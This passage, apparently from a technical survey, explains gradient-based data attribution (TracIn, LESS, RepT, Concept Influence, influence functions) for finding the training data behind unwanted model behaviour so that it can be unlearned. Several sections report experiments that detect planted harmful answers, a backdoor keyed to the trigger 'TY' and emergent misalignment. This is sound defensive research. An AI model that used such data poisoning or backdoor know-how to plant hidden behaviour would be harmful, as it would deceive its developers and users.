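The numerator sums the lengths of all the pushes on $W$, and the denominator sums how far $W$ moved between checkpoints. In a small news classifier, the 102 bias weights, which add a constant to a layer's output, had a larger total push than the roughly 21,000 other weights, although they moved about a sixth as far. Yeh and colleagues then removed the top proponents of each query and retrained. The model's prediction for the correct class fell by an average of 0.065 when the score left out the biases, compared with 0.036 when it included them.

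The ratio was lowest in the first layer, which in a language model holds the word embeddings, a separate list of weights for each word in the vocabulary. A passage has a nonzero gradient only for the words it contains, so the dot product of two passages' gradients can be computed from only the words they share. Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 top proponents from the 50,000 training examples of a toxic-comment classifier. The prediction fell by an average of 0.100 when they ranked examples using the embedding layer and 0.013 when they used the last layer.

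The score would miss paraphrases if it only matched words. Yeh and colleagues argue that it also reflects how a passage uses each word, because the gradient reaches the embeddings through all the higher layers. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the gradients for "not" had a product of 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between "I do not like him" and a sentence with "not only". Special markers at the start and end of every text also let the score connect passages that share no ordinary words. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to classifiers and note that it may not hold for models that generate text.

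Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, reject the reasoning about cancellation. They mislabelled examples in standard language-understanding datasets, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence on validation data, and retrained. The rank correlation between a layer group's cancellation ratio and the resulting accuracy was between −0.3 and 0.3. They also prove that including weights with high cancellation can widen the gap between the scores of a mislabelled example and a clean one. This makes sense if the two examples push a weight in opposite directions, because their effects on that weight then distinguish them. TracIn was also designed to count effects that later cancel, as it did for examples A and C in the two-weight model.

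In the larger models that Vitel and Chhabra tested, early and middle attention layers usually worked best. For Mistral 7B, the best layers gave 10–15% higher accuracy than the worst, which was generally the last layer. However, plain TracIn did best with the embedding layer on the smaller RoBERTa-Large, and on Llama-3.2 1B no choice of layers beat removing examples at random. Both papers give evidence against using the last layer alone, but neither identifies a layer that is safe for every model. A developer who must leave layers out could compare the rankings from several groups of layers before trusting any one ranking.

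### Random projection

Random projection compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers, called a sketch, that keeps information from all the chosen layers. To compute each number in the sketch, multiply every entry of the gradient by its own random number and add the results. Every gradient must use the same random numbers, so that the dot product of two sketches estimates the dot product of the original gradients.

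For example, the gradients $(3, 1, 0, 2)$ and $(2, 0, 1, 1)$ have a dot product of 8. Adding up their entries with the random signs $(+,-,+,+)$ gives 4 for both, and the signs $(+,+,+,-)$ give 2 for both. The estimate from these two sums is the average of $4 \times 4$ and $2 \times 2$, which is 10. Over all 16 sign patterns the products average exactly 8, but single products range from 0 to 24, so using more random sums makes the estimate steadier.

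Garima and colleagues use normally distributed random numbers instead of signs. For gradients $u$ and $v$ and a sketch of $d$ numbers, the variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{\|u\|^2\|v\|^2 + (u \cdot v)^2}{d}.$$

For two unrelated gradients, the typical error in their gradient cosine (the dot product divided by both lengths) is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a sketch of $d$ numbers, so quadrupling the size of the sketch halves the error. The error is about 0.011 for the 8,192 numbers in LESS and 0.004 for the 65,536 that Chang and colleagues used. These errors are small for any one pair, but a search makes many comparisons. If the errors were independent, a few of 365 million unrelated passages would reach a cosine of about 0.02 by chance with the larger sketch, and they could rank above an example that contributed a little to the behaviour.

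Chang and colleagues found that larger sketches improved the results. For models with 154 million and 1 billion weights, the gains started to level off at about 65,536 numbers per sketch. The 8-billion-weight model was still improving at that size, but its index of sketches already took up 87 terabytes, and memory limits kept them from testing larger ones. They suspect that tracing facts about many different people and places needs unusually large sketches.

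Computing a sketch can itself take a lot of computation. For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, an ordinary projection to $d$ numbers takes about $mnd$ multiplications. Garima and colleagues instead multiply the gradient by one small random matrix on each side. This takes about $(m+n)\sqrt{d}$ multiplications, because one input's gradient for a layer is the outer product of two vectors. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a sketch of 4,096 numbers, the count falls from 69 billion to about half a million. The estimate is still correct on average.

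### Gradient cosine in place of the dot product

The gradient cosine divides out the lengths, so that examples with very long gradients no longer dominate the results for unrelated queries:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Chang and colleagues compared the dot product with the cosine on factual queries. They took one more training step on each of the ten top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. When they searched all of C4, the average rise was 0.04 percentage points with the dot product, which often retrieved long, irrelevant texts, and 1.95 points with the cosine. This experiment shows that the cosine finds passages that can still teach the model the answer, but it doesn't show that removing them from the training data would have prevented the model from learning it.

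The dot product can favour long or short texts, depending on how the developer computes a text's loss. Chang and colleagues add up the gradients of all the tokens, so long texts tend to have large gradients. Xia and colleagues average over the tokens, and the gradients of longer answers partly cancel. The dot product therefore strongly favoured short answers in their data, so they used cosine similarity instead.

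The cosine can introduce its own bias towards very short texts. Suppose a long document's gradient has 5 units along the query's gradient and 12 units at right angles to it, because most of the document is about something else. The document's gradient has length 13, so its cosine with the query's gradient is $5/13$, or 0.38. A three-word fragment with 0.5 units along the query's gradient and 0.1 at right angles has a cosine of 0.98. The fragment ranks far higher, although a training step on the document would lower the query's loss ten times as much. A developer assembling a forget set might therefore use the cosine to find candidates and then compare their dot products, or split long documents into passages of similar length.

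Normalisation also means that the scores, now cosines, no longer sum to an estimate of how much a set of examples lowered the loss. Taking the cosine at each checkpoint gives more weight to late checkpoints, whose small gradients would have added little to the original sum.

### Gradients of LoRA adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a model by freezing the original weights and training a small adapter, made of pairs of thin matrices added to the model's layers. For Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues report that the adapter's gradient has less than 2% as many entries as the model has weights.

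This shortcut loses nothing if the developer trained the model with an adapter and the behaviour appeared during that training, because no other weights changed. If the behaviour came from pretraining, the model learned it before the adapter existed, so the developer must add an adapter and train it for a while to get useful gradients. The resulting scores estimate which examples would teach the behaviour to the adapter, and these may not be the examples that taught it to the original model.

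LESS starts with a warm-up run on a random 5% of the candidate data for four epochs. When Xia and colleagues skipped it and used gradients from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, their average benchmark result fell from 49.3 to 46.2, barely above random selection. Warming up on all the data raised the average to 50.5. The choice of layers also matters inside an adapter. In Vitel and Chhabra's tests, using one matrix of the adapter in each attention layer consistently found the largest share of wrong labels.

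### Corrections for Adam

Ding and colleagues found that the plain TracIn formula can rank examples badly for a model trained with Adam. LESS corrects for the optimiser by replacing the training example's gradient with $\Gamma$, the direction in which Adam would move the weights if the example were the next batch:

$$\sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla\ell(w_{t_i}, q),\; \Gamma(w_{t_i}, z)\big).$$

Computing $\Gamma$ requires Adam's two running averages at each checkpoint. Developers often save these averages to resume training, but seldom publish them with a model's weights. LESS takes them from its warm-up run, so they reflect that run, not the model's original training. The average of recent gradients also includes gradients from other batches, so the directions for all the candidates have a shared component.

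Chang and colleagues use a simpler correction, which divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient for that weight and leaves out the average of recent gradients. In a search of about 20 million Wikipedia sentences, the correct answer's probability rose by 0.71 percentage points with this correction and 0.65 without it. Replacing the dot product with the cosine had made a much larger difference, increasing the rise from 0.35 to 0.65 points. The correction must come before random projection, because each number in a sketch mixes all the weights.

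### Stored indexes and nearest-neighbour search

Sketches of the training examples don't depend on the query, so a developer can compute them once and store them in an index. For each new query, the developer only has to compute its gradient and compare it with the stored sketches. In LESS, computing the sketches took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the index filled 17.7 gigabytes. Using the index to choose data for a new task took less than a minute. A reusable index suits unlearning because requests arrive over months or years.

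Chang and colleagues compared each query with every stored sketch. To speed up the search, Garima and colleagues suggest joining each example's sketches from all checkpoints into one list and using a library for approximate nearest-neighbour search. Such a library organises the lists in advance so that it compares a query with only the most promising ones. It can miss some of the highest-scoring examples, but a developer can estimate how many it misses by running an exact search for a sample of queries. Finding opponents requires a second search with the query's gradient negated.

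If the developer changes the checkpoint or the set of layers after building an index, they have to compute all the gradients again.

### A present-day pipeline

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that automates these steps. One of the library's sample configurations looks for the pretraining data behind what SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, knows about biological hazards. The queries are multiple-choice questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

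The pipeline computes a gradient for each question, scales it to length one and averages the results into a single query. It then collects, corrects and compresses the gradients of the training data at one checkpoint. The "build" command stores them on disk, and the "query" command returns the examples with the highest and lowest scores, using either exact search or FAISS, a library for approximate search. If the developer loads a LoRA adapter, Bergson collects gradients only for the adapter.

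For a fixed list of queries, the "score" command doesn't need the index. It streams the training data and keeps only the scores, so it needs little storage and no compression, but each new query requires another pass through the data. Bergson can also store gradients at lower numerical precision, although Quirke and colleagues caution that the effect on accuracy is not well understood.

Each gradient index covers a single checkpoint, so to compute TracInCP, a developer must build one index per checkpoint and add up the scores, weighted by the learning rates. Bergson also includes two methods that follow training more closely. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and approximates the effect of each. MAGIC saves the information needed to work backwards through every training step and calculate how each example affected the query's loss. Quirke and colleagues recommend whichever method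 comes closest to MAGIC within the available budget. In their retraining test, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects, compared with 0.18 for TrackStar, the single-checkpoint method of Chang and colleagues.

### How much tracing remains

| Shortcut | Saving or benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few checkpoints | Cost falls in proportion to their number | Missing examples that mattered at other times |
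| Final checkpoint only | One gradient per example | Examples the model has learned well score near zero |
| Some of the layers | Shorter gradients | The ranking depends on the layers chosen |
| Random projection | 8 billion entries become 65,536 | Chance errors can outrank weak proponents |
| Gradient cosine | Long gradients no longer dominate | Short texts can rank too high, and scores no longer add up to a drop in loss |
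| LoRA adapter only | Under 2% of the entries for Llama-2-7B | Scores may describe the adapter's training instead of the model's |
| Adam correction | A closer match to the real updates | The optimiser's averages may be missing or come from another run |
| Stored index | One new gradient per query | Large storage needs, and approximate search can miss examples |

TracIn is named for tracing the query's loss through training. Random projection and stored indexes preserve this tracing, since they only make each term of the sum less exact or faster to look up. Using only some layers limits the tracing to part of the model. The gradient cosine still compares directions at each checkpoint but drops the sizes of the changes in loss. Using only the final checkpoint removes the tracing completely, and a LoRA warm-up replaces the original training run with a different one.

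Many recent applications use the final checkpoint. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used Bergson to search samples of 5 million sentences from the training data of small language models. One of their methods, which they trace to the 2020 TracIn paper, is the cosine similarity of compressed gradients at the final weights. It uses no learning rates and doesn't sum over the training run. For unlearning, such a score can't show when a behaviour arose or which training steps produced it, but it indicates whether a small gradient ascent step on an example, from the model's current weights, would raise the query's loss.

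## Defining the behaviour to be traced and what the gradients pick up

An influence score depends on the unwanted behaviour only through the query's gradient. For example, when tracing a chatbot's harmful medical advice, a gradient computed from a single bad answer will produce a different list of training examples than one averaged over a hundred. Either list can include examples that have nothing to do with medicine. If the bad answers use bullet points, a training step that teaches the model to write in bullet points can also lower the loss on them.

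One formula covers most of the choices of query. Let $\phi(w)$ be a number that one can compute from the model and that falls as the behaviour gets stronger. The score of a training example $z$ over the checkpoints $w_{t_i}$ is then

$$\sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla\phi(w_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_{t_i}, z).$$

TracInCP is the case where $\phi$ is the loss on the query. Other choices of $\phi$ also work, as long as they are differentiable with respect to the weights.

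### The loss on one output

The simplest choice is $\phi(w) = \ell(w, q)$, the loss on one unwanted output. If the output consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the gradient is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$\nabla\phi(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla\big(-\log p_w(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\big).$$

This suits a request to stop reproducing a song, where the model should no longer produce the exact words. It suits a trait such as harmfulness less well, because most of the tokens in a harmful answer are harmless. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, found that the few unsafe tokens in a long answer have unusually large gradients, but the many harmless ones still outweigh them in the sum.

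Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge on someone. It recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When they computed ordinary influence functions for this answer and grouped the influential training data by theme, the top themes included legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

### The mean over many outputs

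With $m$ unwanted outputs, one can average their losses:

$$\phi(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(w, q_j).$$

Averaging weakens whatever is specific to one output, such as the remarks on free speech in the revenge answer. But it keeps everything the outputs share, which can include their language, tone and layout as well as the trait.

Pan and colleagues deal with the harmless tokens by changing which examples go into the average. They run a safety classifier over the training set of more than 40,000 examples, and people check the fewer than 200 that it flags. They then use the confirmed unsafe examples as the query in place of the model's own outputs, and score each training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's combined gradient. In tests with a few dozen planted unsafe examples, this ranking beat the best existing detectors by up to 7.5% on a standard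 measure of how well a ranking puts the unsafe examples first. For gender bias, where the outputs are short, they used the outputs directly and improved on the detectors by up to 44.1%.

When the developer uses confirmed unsafe examples to compute the scores, a high score means that training on an example would lower the loss on those unsafe examples. This is useful for finding more of the same kind, but less useful for identifying which examples led to the output that somebody complained about. The developer also has to recognise part of the forget set in advance.

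### The contrast between an output and a minimal variant

A contrast query removes shared features by subtraction. Let $q^+$ be the target output and $q^-$ a variant that differs from it only in the behaviour of interest:

$$\phi(w) = \ell(w, q^+) - \ell(w, q^-).$$

Because the loss is a negative log probability, $\phi$ falls when the model comes to favour $q^+$ over $q^-$. A training example's score for $\phi$ is its score for $q^+$ minus its score for $q^-$.

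In a simplified example, gradients have only two entries, one for harmful content and one for bullet points. A harmful bulleted answer has the gradient $(1, 3)$, and a harmless bulleted answer to the same question has $(-1, 3)$. One training example is harmful prose, with gradient $(1, 0)$, and another is a harmless bulleted list, with gradient $(0, 1)$. If the query is the harmful answer alone, the prose scores 1 and the list scores 3. If the query is the contrast between the two answers, whose gradient is $(2, 0)$, the prose scores 2 and the list scores 0. Real gradients don't have labelled entries, and a shared feature cancels only if it affects both gradients in the same way.

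Sindlinger and colleagues traced grammar by contrasting pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Ranking training examples by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts and for two of the four grammatical patterns, but the other two, including reflexive pronouns, required the contrast.

Good variants are harder to find outside grammar. The natural variant of a harmful answer is a safe answer to the same question, but models' safe answers are often short refusals. The difference between the two gradients would then also reflect length and tone, so the developer should write a safe answer that matches the harmful one in both.

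### Outputs weighted by a judge's ratings

A developer can also use another model to sort the outputs. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad material starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They collected ten answers from such a model to each of 44 questions. A second language model, the judge, rated each answer from 0 to 9, with low ratings for misaligned answers.

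Let $s_{ij}$ be the rating of answer $j$ to question $i$, and $\bar{s}_i$ the average rating for that question. Leaving out the details of their loss function, the query is

$$\phi(w) = \sum_i \sum_j (\bar{s}_i - s_{ij})\, \ell(w, y_{ij}),$$

where $\ell(w, y_{ij})$ is the loss on the answer. If three answers have ratings of 1, 2 and 9, the average is 4 and the weights are 3, 2 and −5. The weights for each question always add up to zero, so a feature that contributes the same gradient to every answer cancels. Paulo and colleagues give writing in English and being able to give advice as examples of such features.

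This works like a contrast query without the need to write matched pairs. But the query also picks up anything that correlates with the ratings. If the harmful answers to a question tend to be shorter, for example, the scores will partly reflect length. A question whose ten answers all get the same rating contributes nothing, which could become a problem after unlearning, when most answers may be acceptable.

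One of their checks suggests that the query captured more than the wording of particular questions. They built the query from half of the questions, used the scores to filter the training data, and tested the retrained models on all the questions. The results were much the same as with a query built from all of them.

### A direction that stands for a concept

Kowal and colleagues measure a concept inside the model rather than the probability of an output. For any input $x$, each layer computes a list of numbers $a(w, x)$, called its activations. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in the space of activations that represents a concept such as "evil". One way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations on texts with the concept from those on texts without it. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features,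 some of which have a recognisable meaning.

The dot product of $v$ with the activations measures how strongly the concept is present, so in the notation used here the query is

$$\phi(w) = -\,v \cdot a(w, x).$$

Kowal and colleagues combine its gradient with a correction for curvature, as in an ordinary influence function, and call the result Concept Influence. For the revenge question, the top themes became slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, mostly from the misaligned part of the training data. Changing only the query altered the rankings a great deal. The two kinds of score correlated at between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of four fine-tuning datasets. When Kowal and colleagues filtered the data by each score and retrained, Concept Influence changed the unwanted trait more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets.

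The method has cheaper approximations. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, for input $x$, and let $\nabla_a\ell(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, and ignoring curvature and the overall sign, the score is

$$v^\top J_x J_z^\top\, \nabla_a \ell(z).$$

Replacing $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity matrix leaves $v \cdot \nabla_a\ell(z)$, which no longer depends on the test input. The "projection difference" replaces this gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The "vector filter" drops the model's own answer and computes only how strongly the training example activates the concept. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57.

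On a real dataset of conversations, a model fine-tuned on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked as safest followed instructions as well as one fine-tuned on all of them, and its rating for "evil" was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But on a dataset of mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, which can also cause emergent misalignment, the filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This could be because a wrong calculation strengthens the trait without displaying it. For unlearning, such a filter can find texts that express a concept but can miss those that teach it indirectly.

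### Gradients of internal representations

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that gradients with respect to the weights spread the effect of each example too thinly over billions of numbers. Their method, RepT, computes gradients with respect to the activations of a single layer instead:

$$g_H(z) = \nabla_H\, \ell(w, z),$$

where $H$ holds that layer's activations for each token. They describe each example by a signature $h(z)$, which joins the activations at the last token of the prompt to the gradient at the first token of the answer. The score is the cosine between the signatures of the training example and the unwanted output.

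To test RepT, they planted bad examples in fine-tuning data and counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring examples for an unwanted output were planted ones. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Planted examples | Share of the data | TracIn | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 19% | 45% | 100% |
| Backdoor with the trigger "TY" | 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Answers that replace silver (Ag) with sodium (Na) | 10% | 42% | 21% | 98% |
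| Answers that replace Canada with Korea | 10% | 38% | 26% | 88% |

TracIn and LESS did no better on the backdoor than a random ranking. Li and colleagues attribute this to how similar the poisoned and clean examples were, apart from the trigger and the tone of the answer.

RepT's near-perfect figures are strong evidence that it can detect a planted group, but weaker evidence that it can trace a behaviour to its causes. Half of the signature contains no gradient and only describes the prompt, so two prompts that both contain "TY", or both ask about silver, may well match on that half regardless of what the model learned from them. Li and colleagues compared RepT only with six gradient-based methods, so the test does not show whether a plain search for the trigger word would have done as well. A developer can use RepT to find candidates for a forget set, but its scores do not estimate a drop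 in loss.

RepT can also score the individual tokens of a training example. For a model that wrongly called silver "Na", the highest-scoring token in the retrieved examples was "Na". Such scores could help a developer remove one passage from a long document and keep the rest.

### Answer format and subject matter

Examples that share a subject often share a format too, so a high gradient similarity could come from either. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates the two by rewriting the answers to five benchmarks in seven formats. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. The formats fall into three classes: true/false or yes/no answers, multiple choice with four ways of labelling the options, and JSON.

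This gives 35 datasets, with 64 examples from each. For two datasets $A$ and $B$, let $\hat{c}(A,B)$ be the average gradient cosine between an example from one and an example from the other, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the averages within each dataset. Individual gradients are noisy, which pulls all these averages towards zero, so the paper corrects for the noise:

$$\tilde{c}(A,B) = \frac{\hat{c}(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}.$$

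Two datasets with the same underlying direction would have a corrected cosine of 1. Datasets from different benchmarks but the same format class had values near 0.4. Datasets from the same benchmark but different format classes had values near 0, about the same as datasets that shared neither. The main averages cover eight models from four families. Format also mattered more than task throughout pretraining and later training stages. The gradients excluded the word embedding weights, so shared answer words cannot explain the result through those weights.

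The same bias appears in the data that LESS selected in its original experiments. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples answered with a letter appeared in the selection at 3.7 times their share of the pool, but this only raised them from 0.9% to little more than 3%. The larger change was in long answers, which fell from about 68% of the pool to roughly 14% of the selection. For BBH, a set of reasoning problems, answers with step-by-step reasoning appeared at 2.4 times their share. For TydiQA, where the answers are short, short answers appeared at 1.9 times their share.

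Nearly all the pairs within a benchmark involve different questions, so the experiment shows that gradients do not group by skill, but it does not test whether two texts that state the same fact have similar gradients. It also covers only fine-tuning examples, with the loss computed on the answer alone. When the answer is the single letter "B", that loss reflects little besides format. A passage of pretraining text has much more content to affect its gradient.

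The scores may still be right about the loss. Training on letter answers can make a model better at answering with letters, and *Form Over Content* accepts that matching the format often improves benchmark results. But a high score should not be taken as a sign of shared content.

### Whether the top examples carry the property

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more direct test on pretraining data. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain the property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they had good reason to think the removed sentences had taught the first model the answer. Then they computed influence scores on the first model, using contrast queries, and counted how many of the top ten sentences contained the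 property.

They compared three methods. The simplest is the gradient cosine at the final checkpoint. TrackStar adds a correction estimated from the compressed gradients, and K-FAC adds a closer approximation of the curvature. For the largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the average share of the top ten with the property was:

| Pattern | Correct example | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
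|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity | I'm not playing anymore | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

The gradient cosine was the weakest method overall, though TrackStar did worse on word order in questions. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the property was that one sentence mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. The best method reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

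Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. On reflexive pronouns, all of its top ten sentences had the property, against 30.3% for the best influence method. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so the contrast amounts to a search for "himself", which helps explain the result. BM25 equalled the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other patterns and on facts. It did poorly on facts partly because the contrast reduces the search to the name in the answer, and it did substantially better when it searched for the correct statement alone. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies of facts in which keyword search did better than influence methods, TracIn in one study and TrackStar in the other.

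A keyword search such as BM25 gives the same ranking for every model, including one that never trained on the corpus, so it cannot show what a particular model learned. It is still a useful baseline, because an influence method that retrieves no more relevant text than BM25 has not justified its extra computation.

### Indirect evidence in the training data

Many of the sentences that counted as misses may still have helped the model. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of K-FAC's top results without the grammatical pattern were related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts from Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences contained both names and 66% contained only one. Others had the right relation with the wrong name, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany,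 or contained only a phrase like "capital of".

Their retraining results make this explanation plausible for facts. The full model trained on the first corpus had learned about 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in the data. The second model, trained without the sentences that mention both names and without many that mention only one, still knew more than half of these 113. On Wikipedia, the figure was about 60%. The filter probably missed some supporting sentences, since names take many forms, but the models may also have inferred some answers from related text.

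However, Sindlinger and colleagues judged indirect relevance by how the sentences looked, without removing them and retraining to test whether they mattered. Almost any sentence about a boy has something in common with "The boy hurt himself", so under a loose enough standard, most errors would count as relevant. Some of the retrieved sentences are also hard to defend. About 22% of the results for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", a problem they attributed to normalisation.

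### Style and content in a forget set

For unlearning, these results mean that the highest-scoring examples may share the style of an unwanted output but not its content. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in bulleted lists. A search that starts from its answers could return recipes, packing lists and travel tips. *Form Over Content* cites a 2024 case in which He, Xia and Henderson matched gradients against harmful data and retrieved lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

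Gradient ascent on such a forget set could also look successful. It would make the model worse at writing bulleted lists, a harmless skill, and so raise the loss on the original bulleted answers. A developer who measured only that loss would conclude that the advice was gone, although the model might still give it in prose.

The clearest way to check whether influence scores follow style rather than content is to plant examples in which the two vary independently. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the model on four small groups of texts: dangerous advice in bullet points, dangerous advice in prose, safe advice in bullet points and safe advice in prose. The developer would then use a dangerous bulleted answer as the query. If the safe bulleted texts score higher than the dangerous prose, the scores are following style. Pan and colleagues built a similar check into one of their test datasets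 by mixing 97 unsafe answers with 127 safe answers to unsafe prompts, so a method could not succeed just by recognising the subject of the prompt.

Planted texts show how a method behaves in general, but the developer also needs to check the actual list of candidates. One way is to rewrite the queries in other formats without changing their content, then recompute the scores. Examples that stay near the top in every format are better candidates than those that appear in only one. The developer can also score placebo queries, which have the same format and length as the unwanted outputs but harmless content. An example that scores equally high for the placebo and original queries is probably on the list because of its style. A third check is to divide each format's share of the candidate list by its share of the whole corpus, as *Form Over Content* does for LESS. A ratio far from 1 is a reason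 to read some of the examples before removing anything.

These checks need only gradients and counts. A stronger comparison uses a second forget set, drawn at random from training examples with the same mix of formats and lengths as the candidates. The developer unlearns each set from a separate copy of the model and tests both copies on questions in several formats. If unlearning the random set changes the unwanted behaviour as much as unlearning the high-scoring candidates, the scores add nothing beyond format and length. A third set, chosen by keyword search, would show whether the gradients pick up anything that the search misses.

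## Whether removing high-scoring examples changes the behaviour

The standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the forget set. TracIn does not directly estimate how that model would behave, because its scores describe a run that used all the data, and retraining without an example would change the effect of every later training step.

### An example's share and the effect of removing it

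Let $w$ be the final weights of the full training run, and $w_{-z}$ the final weights of a run that leaves out the example $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on a query $q$ is

$$\text{LOO}(z, q) = \ell(w_{-z}, q) - \ell(w, q).$$

The effect of removing an example is the difference in the query's loss between a training run that includes the example and a second run that leaves it out. It is positive if the loss is higher without the example. The group effect is the same difference when the second run leaves out a set of examples.

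In the two-weight model, training on A and then C left the query's loss at 2, with A's step lowering it by 0.195. Without A, the only step is the one on C, which moves the weights to $(0, -0.1)$ and raises the query's loss from 2 to 2.205. A's leave-one-out effect is therefore 0.205. This is 0.01 larger than the drop from A's step because C's step raises the loss by 0.205 without A's step before it, but by only 0.195 after A's step. In a long run on a real network, removing an example can change the effects of thousands of later steps, so the leave-one-out effect can differ much more from the drop measured at the example's own steps.

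### Two copies of the same example

When the training data contains duplicates, an example can have a high influence score even though removing it alone has no effect. Suppose the two-weight model trains only on two copies of A, alternating between them with a learning rate of 0.1 until it converges. The first weight rises from 0 to 1, and the query's loss falls from 2 to 0.5. Training would end at the same weights if one copy were removed, but the loss would stay at 2 if both were.

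| | Copy used first | Other copy | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drop in loss | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| Rise in loss after removal and retraining | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

When the training set contains two copies of an example, each copy gets about half of the credit under the ideal TracIn score but none under the leave-one-out effect. Deleting one copy would not change the behaviour, and the whole change would appear only when the second was deleted too.

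The leave-one-out effect is the right quantity to measure for a request to delete one record. If retraining without the record gives the same model, there is nothing to unlearn. As Hammoudeh and Lowd stress, the leave-one-out effect is also easy to explain to people outside the field.

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) argues that the effect of removing a single example is a poor measure of what that example contributed, because removal takes away only the information that no other example carries. The paper gives the example of a curve fitted to a few points, where one training point lies on the curve close to the test point. Removing that point leaves the curve unchanged because its two neighbours are enough to fix the curve there. The leave-one-out effect is therefore zero, although the three points together determine the prediction. The paper's method replaces the labels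 with uninformative ones, then gradually restores the true labels, adding up each example's influence along the way.

The Shapley value, computed over the whole training set instead of a single batch, divides the credit between the two copies of A. A copy lowers the loss by 1.5 if it joins an empty set and by nothing if the other copy is already there, so each copy gets the average, 0.75. Two examples with the same effect on every subset always receive the same value. Dividing credit this way is sensible for paying contributors or finding everything that taught a behaviour, but deleting an example with a value of 0.75 need not raise the loss by 0.75.

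When a developer wants to remove a behaviour, the group effect comes closest to what they want to know, but they must choose the group before measuring its effect. Adding up individual effects is not a reliable substitute, since Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a related group is usually larger than the sum of its members' effects.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model, without any retraining. Suppose the weights $w$ minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. If the loss on $z$ receives a small extra weighting $\epsilon$, the minimum moves by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w, z)$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the movement by the query's gradient gives

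$$\text{LOO}(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla\ell(w, q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(w, z).$$

The inverse Hessian corrects for curvature. The same gradient moves the weights less in directions where the average loss curves steeply than in flat ones, because moving them far in a steep direction would sharply raise the loss on the other data. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix removes this correction and leaves the gradient dot product.

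The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), that training reached that minimum, and that removing the example is a small change. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, and $H$ may not have an inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of $H$, but there may be no way to check which constant is right without retraining.

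The estimate can fail even when the loss is convex and training has converged. Suppose the two-weight model trains on A and C until it fits both exactly, with weights $(1, -1)$ and a query loss of 2. A's gradient is then zero, and so is its estimated influence. But retraining from $(0, 0)$ without A gives weights of $(0, -1)$ and a query loss of 4.5. Slightly changing A's weighting would not move the minimum, but removing A leaves no example that constrains the first weight. Yang and colleagues show that with a squared-error loss, influence functions assign zero to every example that the model fits exactly.

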